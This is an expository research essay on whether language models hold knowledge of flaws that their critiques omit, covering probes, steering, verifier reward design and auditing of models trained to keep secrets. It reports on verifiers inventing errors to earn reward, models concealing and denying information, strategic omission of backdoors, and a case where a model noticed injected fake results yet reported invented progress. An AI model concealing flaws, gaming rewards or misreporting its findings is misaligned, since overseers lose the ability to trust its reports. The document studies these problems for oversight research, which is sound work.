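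Strict scoring can also hide partial knowledge. In a 1987 study by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues, a target appeared in one of the four quarters of a screen, and its positions on four of every six trials determined its position on the seventh. People got faster at finding it over thousands of trials, but none could state the rule. To count as aware, they had to report a complete sequence of positions. But the position on the sixth trial alone made two of the quarters twice as likely as the other two. Someone who had noticed only this would have become faster, and the experimenters would have classed them as unaware even if they had reported it.

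Shanks and St. John accept that people's performance often doesn't match their verbal reports, and they think this matters for applied psychology. But they consider it very weak evidence of unconscious learning.

### Whether the conditions are too strict

Several commentaries in the same journal issue objected to these conditions. Keith Holyoak and Merideth Gattis argued that the conditions make tests of awareness almost identical to tests of learning, so in practice no one can show that a person has learned more than they are aware of. Another commentary asked what mechanism could fail to apply knowledge in a test that targets exactly that knowledge and supplies every relevant cue. If no mechanism could, a test that meets both conditions can't detect unconscious knowledge even where it exists.

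Shanks and St. John had already argued that their conditions can be met. They cite an experiment in which people saw pictures, some followed by an electric shock, and continuously indicated how much they expected one. People who reported no link between picture and shock did not react more strongly to the relevant pictures. If they had, that would have been good evidence of unconscious learning. The dispute has continued, and Paul Reber (2013), a neuroscientist and not the Reber of the 1967 experiment, traces it to the need to define this kind of memory by an absence, such as the absence of awareness, which nobody can prove. Researchers who infer hidden knowledge from missing critiques have the same problem, because the next prompt might produce the critique.

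Dienes, Altmann and colleagues (1995), in *Unconscious Knowledge of Artificial Grammars Is Applied Strategically*, instead asked people whether they thought they knew the answer, and recommended two tests. Under the guessing criterion, researchers look only at judgements that people call pure guesses. If these are right more often than chance, people have knowledge that they aren't aware of having. Under the zero-correlation criterion, researchers check whether people are more accurate when they are more confident. If not, people can't tell when they know and when they are guessing.

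These tests concern whether people know that a judgement is right, which is different from knowing why. Dienes and Scott (2005) separated the two in *Measuring unconscious knowledge* by asking 25 people to label each judgement about a letter string as a guess, an intuition, or the result of a rule, a memory or earlier knowledge. An intuition meant having some confidence in the judgement but no idea why it was right. People labelled 81% of their judgements as guesses or intuitions, and about 65% of these were right. Even the guesses alone were right more often than chance. When people cited a rule or a memory, they were right about 76% of the time.

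Native speakers can likewise be sure that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to explain why. A high verdict score without a useful critique resembles this intuition, and a person who has only an intuition isn't withholding a reason. Researchers could check whether a model's verdicts are more accurate when its scores are closer to 0 or 1, which would show whether the scores indicate how reliable the verdicts are. They would still need to ask whether the critique task was fair, because a model that relied on the digit-sum check could pass this test without being able to name a wrong digit.

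### The two conditions applied to critiques

In some of OpenAI's synthetic tasks, a valid critique required more information than a correct verdict. A model that rejected 412 + 305 = 727 because of the digit sums could report its reason accurately, but the oracle would still reject the critique if it didn't name the wrong digit. In the reading-comprehension task, a model might know that the answer to question 2 is wrong without knowing which of the other three options is right. It would have to guess, and two times out of three it would get no credit for what it knew. These cases fail the Information Criterion, as does asking people for rules when they have learned letter pairs.

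Training by imitation creates another mismatch, because the critic learns to write what a labeler would probably write. If labelers usually complain about missing details, the most likely critique may be about a missing detail even when the answer also has a wrong date. The model learns to give verdicts by imitation too, but "Yes" (the answer is flawed) is correct for either flaw, so the verdict doesn't require choosing between them.

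That difference can produce a large gap in a model that hides nothing. Suppose a model suspects four different flaws in each answer, and each suspicion has an independent 30% chance of being right. The chance that an answer has at least one of these flaws is

1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76.

Suppose a model has four independent suspicions about each answer, and each suspicion has a 30% chance of being correct. If the model calls every such answer flawed, it is right 76% of the time, but a critique that describes one suspicion is right only 30% of the time. The gap is 46 percentage points, even though the model cannot distinguish the correct suspicions from the false ones. Listing all four would cover every real flaw among them, but on average 2.8 of the four would be false.

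A single critique is also a less sensitive measure than a score. When the discriminator chooses between two summaries, scores of 0.52 and 0.48 count for as much as scores of 0.99 and 0.01, so a slight tendency in the right direction is enough. To get credit for a critique, the model has to write a sentence that describes a valid flaw. If it would do so in 5% of its attempts, a single critique will usually fail to show that it can. With eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 34%, and with 80 it is 98%. The eight critiques per summary that OpenAI tried in 2022 may therefore have been too few.

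### What a fairer test would include

Sampling more critiques of each answer is the easiest change, but the prompts should also vary. When Park and colleagues repeated one question about moral reasoning, the models tended to miss the same cases each time. Researchers should also sample the same number of critiques of a corrected version of each answer, so that a critic doesn't get credit for naming the real flaw by luck in a long list of complaints.

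A test could also use direct questions, like the recognition test for letter pairs. The model would see a flawed answer with four descriptions of the flaw, only one of them true, and choose one or answer "none". Suppose it chose correctly 90% of the time, but named the same flaws in only 40% of its own critiques. It would then be able to recognize flaws that the open request for a critique didn't bring out. The researchers would also show it the same options with the corrected answer, to check that it wasn't just choosing the most plausible description.

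But direct questions can supply the knowledge they are supposed to measure. In an experiment that Shanks and St. John describe, people learned which pictures went together. They seemed aware of 18% of the relationships in a recognition test afterwards, but 77% when the experimenters had also asked about the relationships during learning. Similarly, a model that reads "the date in the second paragraph is wrong" can check the date for the first time, so success doesn't show that the flaw had influenced its earlier verdict.

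Critiques that only partly describe a flaw should also get credit. "Something is wrong with the dates" isn't a full critique under OpenAI's instructions, but it's better evidence of knowledge than a complaint about style. Scorers could record separately whether a critique identifies the right type of error, the right passage, and the exact flaw. This would show how much of the measured gap comes from requiring complete descriptions. Scorers would also need to check whether the model makes the same vague complaints about corrected answers.

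### Rewarding a verifier for real errors

Even the best prompt may not get the model to write the best critique it can. Researchers can train it to do so by rewarding it for naming real flaws, then check whether its critiques become as good as its verdicts. This makes training a stronger test of premise 3 than any prompt.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, show how much depends on what the reward covers. Their model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes and checks mathematical proofs. They started with 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample of them. Complete and rigorous proofs scored 1, proofs with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and fundamentally flawed proofs scored 0.

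They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier, which reads a problem and a proof, describes any issues it finds, and gives a score. If the output was in the right format, the reward was

1 − |verifier's score − mathematicians' score|.

A verifier that gives 0 to a proof that deserves 0 receives the full reward, whether it describes the real error or invents one. Shao and colleagues recognized this as a serious weakness because a verifier could learn to score proofs correctly while making up the problems it lists.

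To solve this, the researchers added a second model, a meta-verifier, that judges whether the issues listed in the verifier's analysis exist and whether they justify its score. They trained it to predict mathematicians' quality ratings of a set of analyses. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's quality score. If the verifier gives a correct score but cites an entirely invented error, and the meta-verifier detects this and gives the analysis 0, the verifier now gets no reward.

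On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. So a model's explanations can improve without its verdicts becoming more accurate. Before this change, the reward didn't depend on whether the issues were real, so a gap measured then would have been partly a product of the reward.

It's less clear that the training brought out errors that the verifier had previously detected but not reported. The meta-verifier produced both the quality ratings and the reward, so the verifier may have just learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. The rating also depends on whether the listed issues are real and justify the score, and an analysis can meet that standard without listing every error. Suppose the verifier reported one real error and one invented error in a proof before training, and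 only the real one afterward. Its analysis has improved, but it reports no new errors. To find out whether training led the verifier to report more real errors, researchers would have to count them in its analyses before and after training, using mathematicians' notes on the same proofs.

Shao and colleagues also found that when they asked the proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward so that the proof counted for 76% and the self-assessment for 24%. A worthless proof then scores 0.24 if the model accurately describes its errors, and zero if the model claims it is correct. They report that the trained model typically identified the real issues in proofs it couldn't complete. Without such a reward, the self-assessment would have been a poor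 test of what the model could be trained to report.

### Training judgement and helpful criticism separately

*Critique-RL* describes a related problem with the opposite kind of reward. One model, the actor, answers a question. A critic judges the answer and comments on it, and the actor writes a revised answer. In the first experiments, the critic's reward depended only on the results of the revision. Its comments became more helpful, but it didn't get reliably better at judging answers. Depending on the exact reward, the critic encouraged the actor either to keep wrong answers or to change right ones.

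The solution was to train the critic in two stages. In stage I, the critic gets a reward for a correct verdict on the original answer. In stage II, it gets a reward when the revised answer is correct. It also gets a smaller reward for a correct verdict and a penalty for drifting too far from the stage I model. The table shows the results for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on the MATH collection of competition problems.

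| Critic | Correct verdicts | Correct revised answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| After stage I | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| After stage II | 82.8% | 48.6% |
| After a second round of both stages | 86.5% | 51.0% |
| Stage II without stage I | 79.7% | 47.6% |

Without a critic, the actor got 36.9% of the problems right. Stage I improved the critic's verdicts by about 12 percentage points but improved the revised answers by less than two. Better judgement by itself evidently didn't improve the criticism as much.

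The full training made the critic's comments more useful as well as its verdicts more accurate. In a separate comparison, the researchers supplied perfect information about which answers were wrong, so only the usefulness of the comments mattered. The actor got 53.3% of the problems right with the fully trained critic, compared with 48.4% with the critic after supervised fine-tuning.

None of these figures is a discrimination–critique gap, because the researchers scored the critic's comments by whether the revised answer was right and didn't check whether the comments described a real flaw. An actor might correct its answer after a false complaint because it worked through the problem again. It might also fail to use a good critique, which may have happened on TheoremQA, a harder set of problems that the critic hadn't trained on. The critic's verdicts there improved by the 26.75 points mentioned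 earlier, but correct revised answers rose only from 15.3% to 16.8% with the smaller model and from 20.5% to 21.4% with a larger one. Many of these problems were probably too hard for the actor, whatever the critic told it.

### Knowledge brought out and knowledge newly taught

Suppose a later experiment measures the gap properly and finds that training closes it. Training could have elicited knowledge the model already had, by getting it to describe flaws it already represented. Or training could have taught the model to find flaws it couldn't locate before, in which case its earlier critiques weren't leaving out any knowledge. The critiques could be identical either way, so researchers would need other experiments to tell which happened.

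| Experiment | Expected result if training brings knowledge out | Expected result if training teaches something new |
|---|---|---|
| Train the critic on different amounts of data | the gap closes after a few examples | the gap closes slowly as examples accumulate |
| Leave some kinds of flaw out of the training data | the critic also names those flaws, if the original model detected them | improvement is mostly limited to the kinds in the training data |
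| Train a probe on the original model's hidden states | the probe can already identify the flaws that the critic later names | the probe can't identify them |

The amount of data matters because a few dozen examples can show a model what sort of answer people want, but they can't easily teach it to find errors throughout mathematics or programming. Selecting something that a model already computes takes few labels, as in Leike's neuron example. But a simple trick such as the digit-sum check may also take few examples to learn, so fast improvement isn't conclusive evidence that the model already had the knowledge.

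For the transfer experiment, researchers might train a critic on arithmetic slips and wrong citations, then test it on circular arguments and missing cases. They would need to measure discrimination on these unseen flaws before and after training. If the original model could already detect circular arguments, and training doesn't improve its verdicts but it starts to describe the circularity, elicitation is the better explanation. If its verdicts improve too, it may have learned a general method of checking, which would also transfer to new flaws. Psychologists have used the same kind of experiment to study what people learn from artificial grammars. In one study that Shanks and St. John cite, after seeing letter strings, people classified sequences of musical tones from the same grammar slightly better than chance, so they can't have relied only on remembered letters.

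The probe comparison needs a probe that predicts the type or location of the flaw, since one that predicts only whether an answer is flawed would not show what a critique could contain. The original model's weights stay fixed while the probe trains. A successful probe could still have learned some of the task on its own, and a probe may fail only because it is too simple to extract the information.

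*Critique-RL* offers some indirect evidence. In reinforcement learning, the critic receives a numerical reward instead of an example critique to copy, so training reinforces only critiques the critic has already written. This seems to suggest that training elicits an ability the model already had. But the critic trained for 500 steps in each stage, after supervised training on 6,000 critiques, and many small changes can add up to an ability the original model didn't have. The verdict reward also gives the critic information about which answers are wrong, which it may not have had before.

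The results on SVAMP, a set of word problems that the critic hadn't trained on, fit elicitation somewhat better. For the larger model, the two training stages raised the share of correct revised answers from 83.0% to 89.7%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer in ten attempts rose only from 95.7% to 97.0%. The earlier critic and the actor could therefore already solve most of the problems within ten attempts, and training made success more consistent. However, the second figure had little room to rise, and both figures measure the actor's answers rather than the critiques. The same comparison for critiques would measure how often the original critic names a flaw at least once in many attempts, and how often the trained critic names it in one.

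Training might also fail to close the gap. If researchers reward the critic directly for naming real flaws, and it still doesn't name flaws that it reliably detects, it becomes more plausible that it can't. The researchers would first have to rule out that the reward was poor, that the training was too short, or that earlier training caused the failure, since developers can train a model to deny what it knows.

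## Evidence from the model's hidden states

Verdicts and critiques are both outputs, so comparing them can't reveal knowledge that affects neither. A model might miss a bug in its verdict and in all of its critiques even though its hidden states differ between the buggy program and the corrected one. Researchers look for such differences with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict some property, such as whether an answer is correct. Probes give researchers a second way to look for unexpressed knowledge, without relying on what the model writes about an answer.

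They then compare internal scores, which come from a probe that reads the hidden states, with external scores, which use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for simple facts. They asked each of three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) roughly 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. The models answered without access to documents.

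A single reply is a poor measure of what a model knows, because it varies with the wording of the question and with the random choice of tokens. Gekhman and colleagues instead define knowledge by ranking. For each question, they take every pair of one correct and one plausible but incorrect answer, and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than any external score does.

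To get candidate answers, the researchers took each model's most likely answer, sampled 1,000 more, and added the correct answer from a database if the model hadn't produced it. They used three external scores. Two were the probability of generating the answer, with and without an adjustment for its length. For the third, they asked the model whether a proposed answer was correct and calculated a verdict score as OpenAI had, although they prompted these models rather than fine-tuning them for the task. The internal score came from a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. They trained the probe on separate questions.

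One example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows Gemma's scores.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Verdict score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
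| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. By verdict score, "Volvo Buses" ranks above three of the incorrect answers and ties with the fourth, "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranks above two. Ties don't count, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

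However, the probe scores all six answers below 0.5, so researchers who used it to judge each answer separately would reject even the two correct ones. Its knowledge of the B58 shows up only when they compare scores for answers to the same question. Similarly, the clinical models might have looked better if Zhang and Beheshti had compared scores within each pair of notes.

The probe's average K was higher than that of every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40%. (With a gap of this size, if the best external score ordered 50% of pairs correctly, the probe ordered 70% of pairs correctly.) The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because Llama's verdict scores were good. The verdict score was always the best of the external scores, so these models could often recognize an answer that they were unlikely to generate.

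In 9% of the questions, the probe scored the correct answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure falls to 7.2% after excluding questions where the model produced the right answer in other words. An answer with a 0.3% chance of appearing on each attempt would appear at least once in 1,000 attempts about 95% of the time, so most of these answers must have been less likely than that.

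Luck probably explains little of this. Counts in the paper's appendix imply an average of more than 200 different candidates for each question about a spouse, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. A probe that only learned how likely the model is to generate each answer would also fail, because it would rank an answer that the model never generates near the bottom. The probe might instead favor names written in the database's style, which is harder to rule out because every correct example in training matched the database's wording exactly. Adding wrong names from the same database to the candidates would test for that.

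These results suggest that repeated sampling can fail to reveal a flaw that the model represents. Eight critiques may all omit it, and apparently a thousand may too. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates.

### Facts and flaws

*Inside-Out* measures a different gap from the discrimination–critique gap. Gekhman and colleagues count the verdict score as external, so their gap is between the hidden states and the best external score they tried. A model could have a large gap of one kind without having the other.

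Part of the internal gap may also be a failure of elicitation. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the researchers tried only three and used only one wording to ask the model for a verdict. A better prompt or a fine-tuned discriminator might have extracted more information from the same hidden states.

For a one-line fact, ranking answers is close to knowing what is wrong with them. If the probe ranks "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", that ranking gives nearly all of the critique, which is that the manufacturer is Volvo, not BMW. Gekhman and colleagues point out that classifying single answers as right or wrong is weaker evidence, since a model can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. For a two-page proof, even a perfect ranking of sound proofs above flawed ones wouldn't show which lemma is false.

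### Correlates and unused information

A probe, like a discriminator, may learn a shortcut. Because it is a separate program, it may also find information that the model never uses, or work out the answer itself. For example, the hidden states for 412 + 305 = 727 contain all three numbers in some form, so a powerful enough probe could do the addition and classify the sum as wrong even if the model hadn't checked it.

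Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to memorize by also training probes on labels assigned to words at random. If a probe does well on random labels, its success on real labels is weaker evidence about the model. Linear probes like the one in *Inside-Out* are less able to memorize, but they may still detect something that correlates with correctness rather than correctness itself.

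The dispute over correlates became sharper after Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find truth in hidden states without any labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. This was attractive for scalable oversight, since people can't label answers that they can't evaluate. The method turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no. After removing the average difference between the "yes" and "no" versions, it trains a probe to give each statement a probability of being true, p₊ and p₋, while minimizing

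(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term stops the probe from assigning a probability of 0.5 to every statement. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average 4% more accurate than asking the models directly. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers.

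Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that many properties other than truth satisfy this formula. For example, a probe could output p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h, where h is any property of the question that is either 1 or 0, such as whether it mentions a banana. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so both terms of the formula are zero. The formula therefore can't distinguish this probe from one that detects truth.

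Their experiments showed that this problem occurs in practice. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, the method tended to detect which word had been added. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it often detected what Alice thought. The second failure is more worrying for oversight because a probe might find what reviewers believe instead of what is true, which is also Filan's worry about discriminators.

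Labels for right and wrong answers avoid the problem with the formula, but they don't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Testing that requires an experiment on the hidden states. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property from the hidden states and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A probe's accuracy in reading the property was a poor guide to how much removing it changed the predictions. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark changed the hidden states of false statements so that a model treated them as true. They found that two probes could be about equally accurate even though one found a direction with much more influence on the model's outputs.

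Gekhman and colleagues read the hidden states but didn't alter them. Their probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model can use it, which is necessary for the information to count as latent knowledge.

### Errors that a model corrects without comment

Some models seem to use knowledge of an error that they never mention. Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they give a final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors at the start of that reasoning and let the models continue.

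In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted reasoning adds three and four to get six, and the model continues from that error to get ten eggs and $20. In its final answer, the model adds three and four correctly, gets nine eggs, and gives the right total of $18. It never mentions the mistake. Phan and colleagues call this a "hidden critique ability".

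The table gives their results for grade-school problems. The middle columns come from two variants, one that hid the question from the model and one that forced the final answer to begin with "Based on my thinking above". The last column gives the share of runs with wrong reasoning but no planted error that still ended in a right answer.

| Model | Silent recovery from a planted error | Question hidden | "Based on my thinking above" | Recovery from the model's own faulty reasoning |
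|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 12% | 12% | 5% |
| R1-8B | 55% | 41% | 32% | 11% |
| R1-14B | 77% | 62% | 55% | 7% |
| R1-32B | 74% | 67% | 63% | 9% |

The three R1 models openly corrected a planted error in under 6% of runs, while Qwen3-4B did so in 43%. The models recovered from their own errors on at most 1.9% of all questions, which for R1-8B is about 11% of the runs in which its reasoning went wrong.

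The contrast doesn't necessarily mean that models can't detect their own mistakes. R1-32B got 94% of these problems right without interference, so most planted errors were in problems it could solve, while its own errors were in the few it couldn't.

A model can also correct an error without detecting it. When R1-32B writes "3 + 4 =" in its final answer, 7 is the obvious next token whether or not anything in its hidden states represents the earlier 6 as a mistake. Phan and colleagues hid the question to test whether the models were solving the problem again. But in their example, the faulty reasoning still contains the 16, the 3 and the 4, which are all the model needs to redo the calculation. They ruled out memorized answers fairly well, since recovery was about as common on newly written problems.

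Their case for detection therefore depends on the hidden states. They averaged these over the tokens of the final answer and trained a linear probe, which separated silent recoveries from runs with no planted error almost perfectly. This comparison doesn't involve the models' own errors, and the probe could have been detecting only that the earlier reasoning was faulty. So the researchers also tested it on runs with a planted error that the model failed to correct. It classified 64% to 68% of these as recoveries, compared with about 99% of actual recoveries. A new probe, trained only on runs with planted errors, could also distinguish recoveries from failures.

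That means faulty reasoning can't be the whole explanation, but the final answers differ too. One set contains the right numbers and contradicts the reasoning before it, while the other repeats the wrong numbers. A probe that reads hidden states from those answers could pick up the contradiction after the model has written it. Hidden states from just before the final answer would be better evidence that the model detected the error before answering.

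Phan and colleagues then tested whether the difference affects what the models do. They subtracted the average hidden state of the error-free runs from that of the recoveries and added the resulting direction to the hidden states at one layer while the model worked, a technique called steering. On ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, adding the direction raised accuracy by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4.2 points. The effect was larger on problems with planted errors. Qwen3-4B got 77% of these right without steering, nearly 90% with the direction added, and slightly over 50% with it subtracted. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

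In one problem, a man earns $30 a day and works for "an entire week", and a proposed solution multiplies his daily pay by five. R1-32B accepted this solution without steering, but with steering it objected that a week has seven days.

So the direction influences error detection, unlike many things a probe can find. But it is the same for every problem, so it can't contain a fact specific to one of them, such as that a week has seven days. The tokens most closely associated with it include "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly". It may make the model more likely to check, and the check then finds the error. In that case, steering works like the reworded prompt in the study by Park and colleagues and doesn't show that the model had already found the error.

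### What a model could say and what it only computes

The most useful distinction for the 2022 claim would be between information that a model could put into words and information that only guides its processing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) propose a way to draw this distinction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the idea by comparison with people, who can describe an image that comes to mind but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

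Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a hidden state makes a model more likely to produce. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the hidden state affects the model's last hidden states, at that point in the text and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. For a hidden state h, the lens then scores every token by

softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

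where norm rescales the result, W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its last hidden state into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate a general readiness to produce a word from its use in one particular context. Each token gets its own direction in the hidden states. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary by two neuroscientists, call this set of directions a "reportable subframe".

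Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers asked it to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens captures, typically 6% to 7% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping the part that the lens captures put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and this effect vanished when the researchers prevented the swap from changing the part that the lens captures.

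In another experiment, the model had to infer an unstated concept, such as the animal that spins webs, to answer a question about it. The researchers built a probe for this concept and split it in the same way. Swapping the part that the lens could capture changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest, which made up at least 85% of the probe's variance, did so in only 28%, and in 6% when the first part was held fixed. The model therefore made little use of most of what the probe read for this task.

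A test with eight short passages is the closest parallel to a verdict without an explanation. For a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced the Spanish direction in the model's hidden states with the French one. This changed the model's answer to French when it was asked which language the passage was in, and changed its example of a famous author in that language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish, and when the passage contained a French sentence, it still answered that the language had changed partway through.

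A model can therefore detect that something doesn't fit through a process that its descriptions don't depend on. That makes the 2022 interpretation more plausible, since a discriminator and a critic could draw on different parts of the same hidden states. But the separation was artificial, because without the swap the model could both detect the change and name the language.

The lens is better at showing what a model is ready to say than what it can't say. In a further test, the model continued text with a fixed line width and broke the lines in the right places, which requires tracking their length. No numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered correctly. The model had been using this information before the question made it reportable. If a flaw doesn't appear in the lens while a model writes a vague critique, a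 more direct question might still get the model to report it.

The lens sometimes shows an objection that is missing from the output. During a safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for recent research and received fabricated results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" as the model read the results, but the model's reply didn't mention them and reported invented research progress instead. It looks like the model detected the flaw and could have named it. However, this is a single case, and the evidence comes from reading the words in the lens, without a swap to test their effect.

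To apply the method to critiques, researchers would need answers that a model confidently calls flawed without naming the flaw. If a summary gives the wrong year, they could check whether "year" or "date" appears in the lens while the model reads the summary, and whether strengthening the direction for that word makes the critique mention the year. A correct summary would serve as a control. A circular proof would be harder to test, because the basic lens assigns directions only to single tokens and so has no direction for "the proof of Lemma 4 assumes the theorem".

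## Reasons for silence and what they say about honesty

Suppose researchers show that a model represents the circular step in a proof and uses that representation to judge the proof flawed, but its critique mentions only the notation. The critique omits knowledge the model has. Whether the omission is dishonest depends on the reason for it, and there are at least five possible reasons. Researchers can try to tell them apart by changing the prompt, the incentive, the number of critiques they sample, or the author of the answer.

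### Five reasons for leaving out a known flaw

**The model may be able to use the knowledge to reach a verdict but not to write a critique.** Anthropic's experiment with the Spanish passage artificially created this kind of separation. In such a case, a new prompt or a hundred more attempts shouldn't produce the missing critique, and it shouldn't matter who wrote the answer. Long training might help, but it would do so by teaching the model to describe something it couldn't describe before.

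Some knowledge is hard to state briefly because it rests on many weak cues. Suppose a model judges whether a study's data are invented by using 25 independent features, such as how evenly the last digits are spread. Each feature points to the right verdict only 60% of the time. A majority vote of the 25 is right about 85% of the time, but no single feature would make a convincing critique. If researchers ask for one specific flaw, they would probably get a different weak complaint each time. A prompt that also accepts "several things about these numbers look suspicious" would probably work better.

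A model that learned to write critiques by imitating people may leave out flaws that they would have left out. If only one labeler in fifty would have mentioned a certain flaw, a model that copies them faithfully will mention it in about 2% of its critiques, so finding it will probably require sampling many critiques. Asking for the critique a specialist would write should also help reveal the flaw, if the model has learned how specialists write.

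A model may omit flaws it can detect because training favored critiques that users like or that raters find plausible. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that models can become overly agreeable when training gives too much weight to people's preferences. An overly agreeable model should criticize an answer more harshly when the user presents it as a stranger's work or asks for severe criticism. If raters rewarded plausibility, the flaws the model omits should mostly be ones that raters found hard to check.

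**Concealment.** The model may leave out a flaw because reporting it would interfere with some aim, such as keeping a backdoor in a program. The former OpenAI employee's memo defines this kind of strategic omission. If so, the model should still report equally difficult flaws when the stakes are low, and it might report a backdoor in a rival's program but not the same one in its own.

| Reason | Different prompt | Different incentive | More critiques | Same answer, different named author |
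|---|---|---|---|---|
| No route into words | no change | no quick change | no change | no change |
| Many weak cues | helps if a general suspicion is acceptable | little change | varied, weak complaints | little change |
| Imitation | helps if it describes a more expert critic | rewarding real flaws helps | the flaw appears occasionally | changes only if human critics treat the authors differently |
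| Rewards for pleasing critiques | helps if it asks for severity | helps if pleasing people no longer pays | little change | harsher on a stranger's work than on the user's |
| Concealment | a direct question may get a denial | depends on what disclosure would cost | little change, apart from slips | reports the flaw in a rival's work but not in its own |

These are predictions, and several reasons could apply to the same critique. A model may miss more flaws in its own answers than in another author's without hiding anything, because its own answers contain the errors it failed to avoid. When researchers compare critiques across authors, they should therefore keep the text the same and change only the author's name.

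When Shao and colleagues rewarded their proof-writing model for accurate self-assessment, it became more accurate about the flaws in its own proofs. This result is more consistent with a poor incentive to report flaws than with an inability to put them into words, although the training may also have taught the model to find more errors.

Asking a model why it left something out is unlikely to establish the reason. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what models say they would do in a described situation with what they do. When researchers asked directly, the correlation was only 0.04, and the models understated their harmful behavior. Asking about a generic subject instead of the model itself removed most of the understatement, but the answers then seemed to reflect what the models knew about AI assistants in general. Even a frank answer may therefore not accurately describe the model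 that gives it.

### Models trained to keep a secret

With ordinary critiques, researchers have to infer that the model is withholding something. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models to use a piece of information but not disclose it. They made three families of models:

- The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to work it out from examples of hints.
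- The second receives an ordinary request together with an encoded instruction, such as to reply in three sentences. It follows the instruction but doesn't reveal it.
- The third gives advice that fits a user of one gender, and denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

The researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets by giving them tasks that required the information, such as questions whose right answer depends on the user's gender. The trained models did much better than the original models, and about as well as the originals did when the prompt contained the secret.

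The researchers then played an auditing game in which a smaller model, the auditor, had to guess the secret. In the baseline condition, the auditor received only a prompt and the secret-keeping model's reply. In each of the other conditions, it also received the results of a method for drawing out the secret, and the researchers measured how much its guesses improved.

When the prompts asked for the secret directly, the most successful methods had the model continue a text in which the disclosure had already begun. With these methods, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but much less often for the secret word. Methods that read the model's hidden states also helped in most settings, though less. The researchers suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret, which leaves little in the hidden states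 to find. Making the output more random hardly helped.

A model can use knowledge that it leaves out of its answers and even denies having, and asking again may not get the model to reveal it. The result also shows that a prompt can make a large difference even when a model is concealing something, which makes concealment harder to distinguish from imitation.

The experiment provides little evidence about how often models withhold information without this training. Cywiński and colleagues note that secrets acquired over several stages of ordinary training may be spread more widely through a model and be harder to extract. The secrets they tested were also simple. The auditor had a 50% chance of guessing the user's gender, but would have a much lower chance of guessing which step of a long proof is circular.

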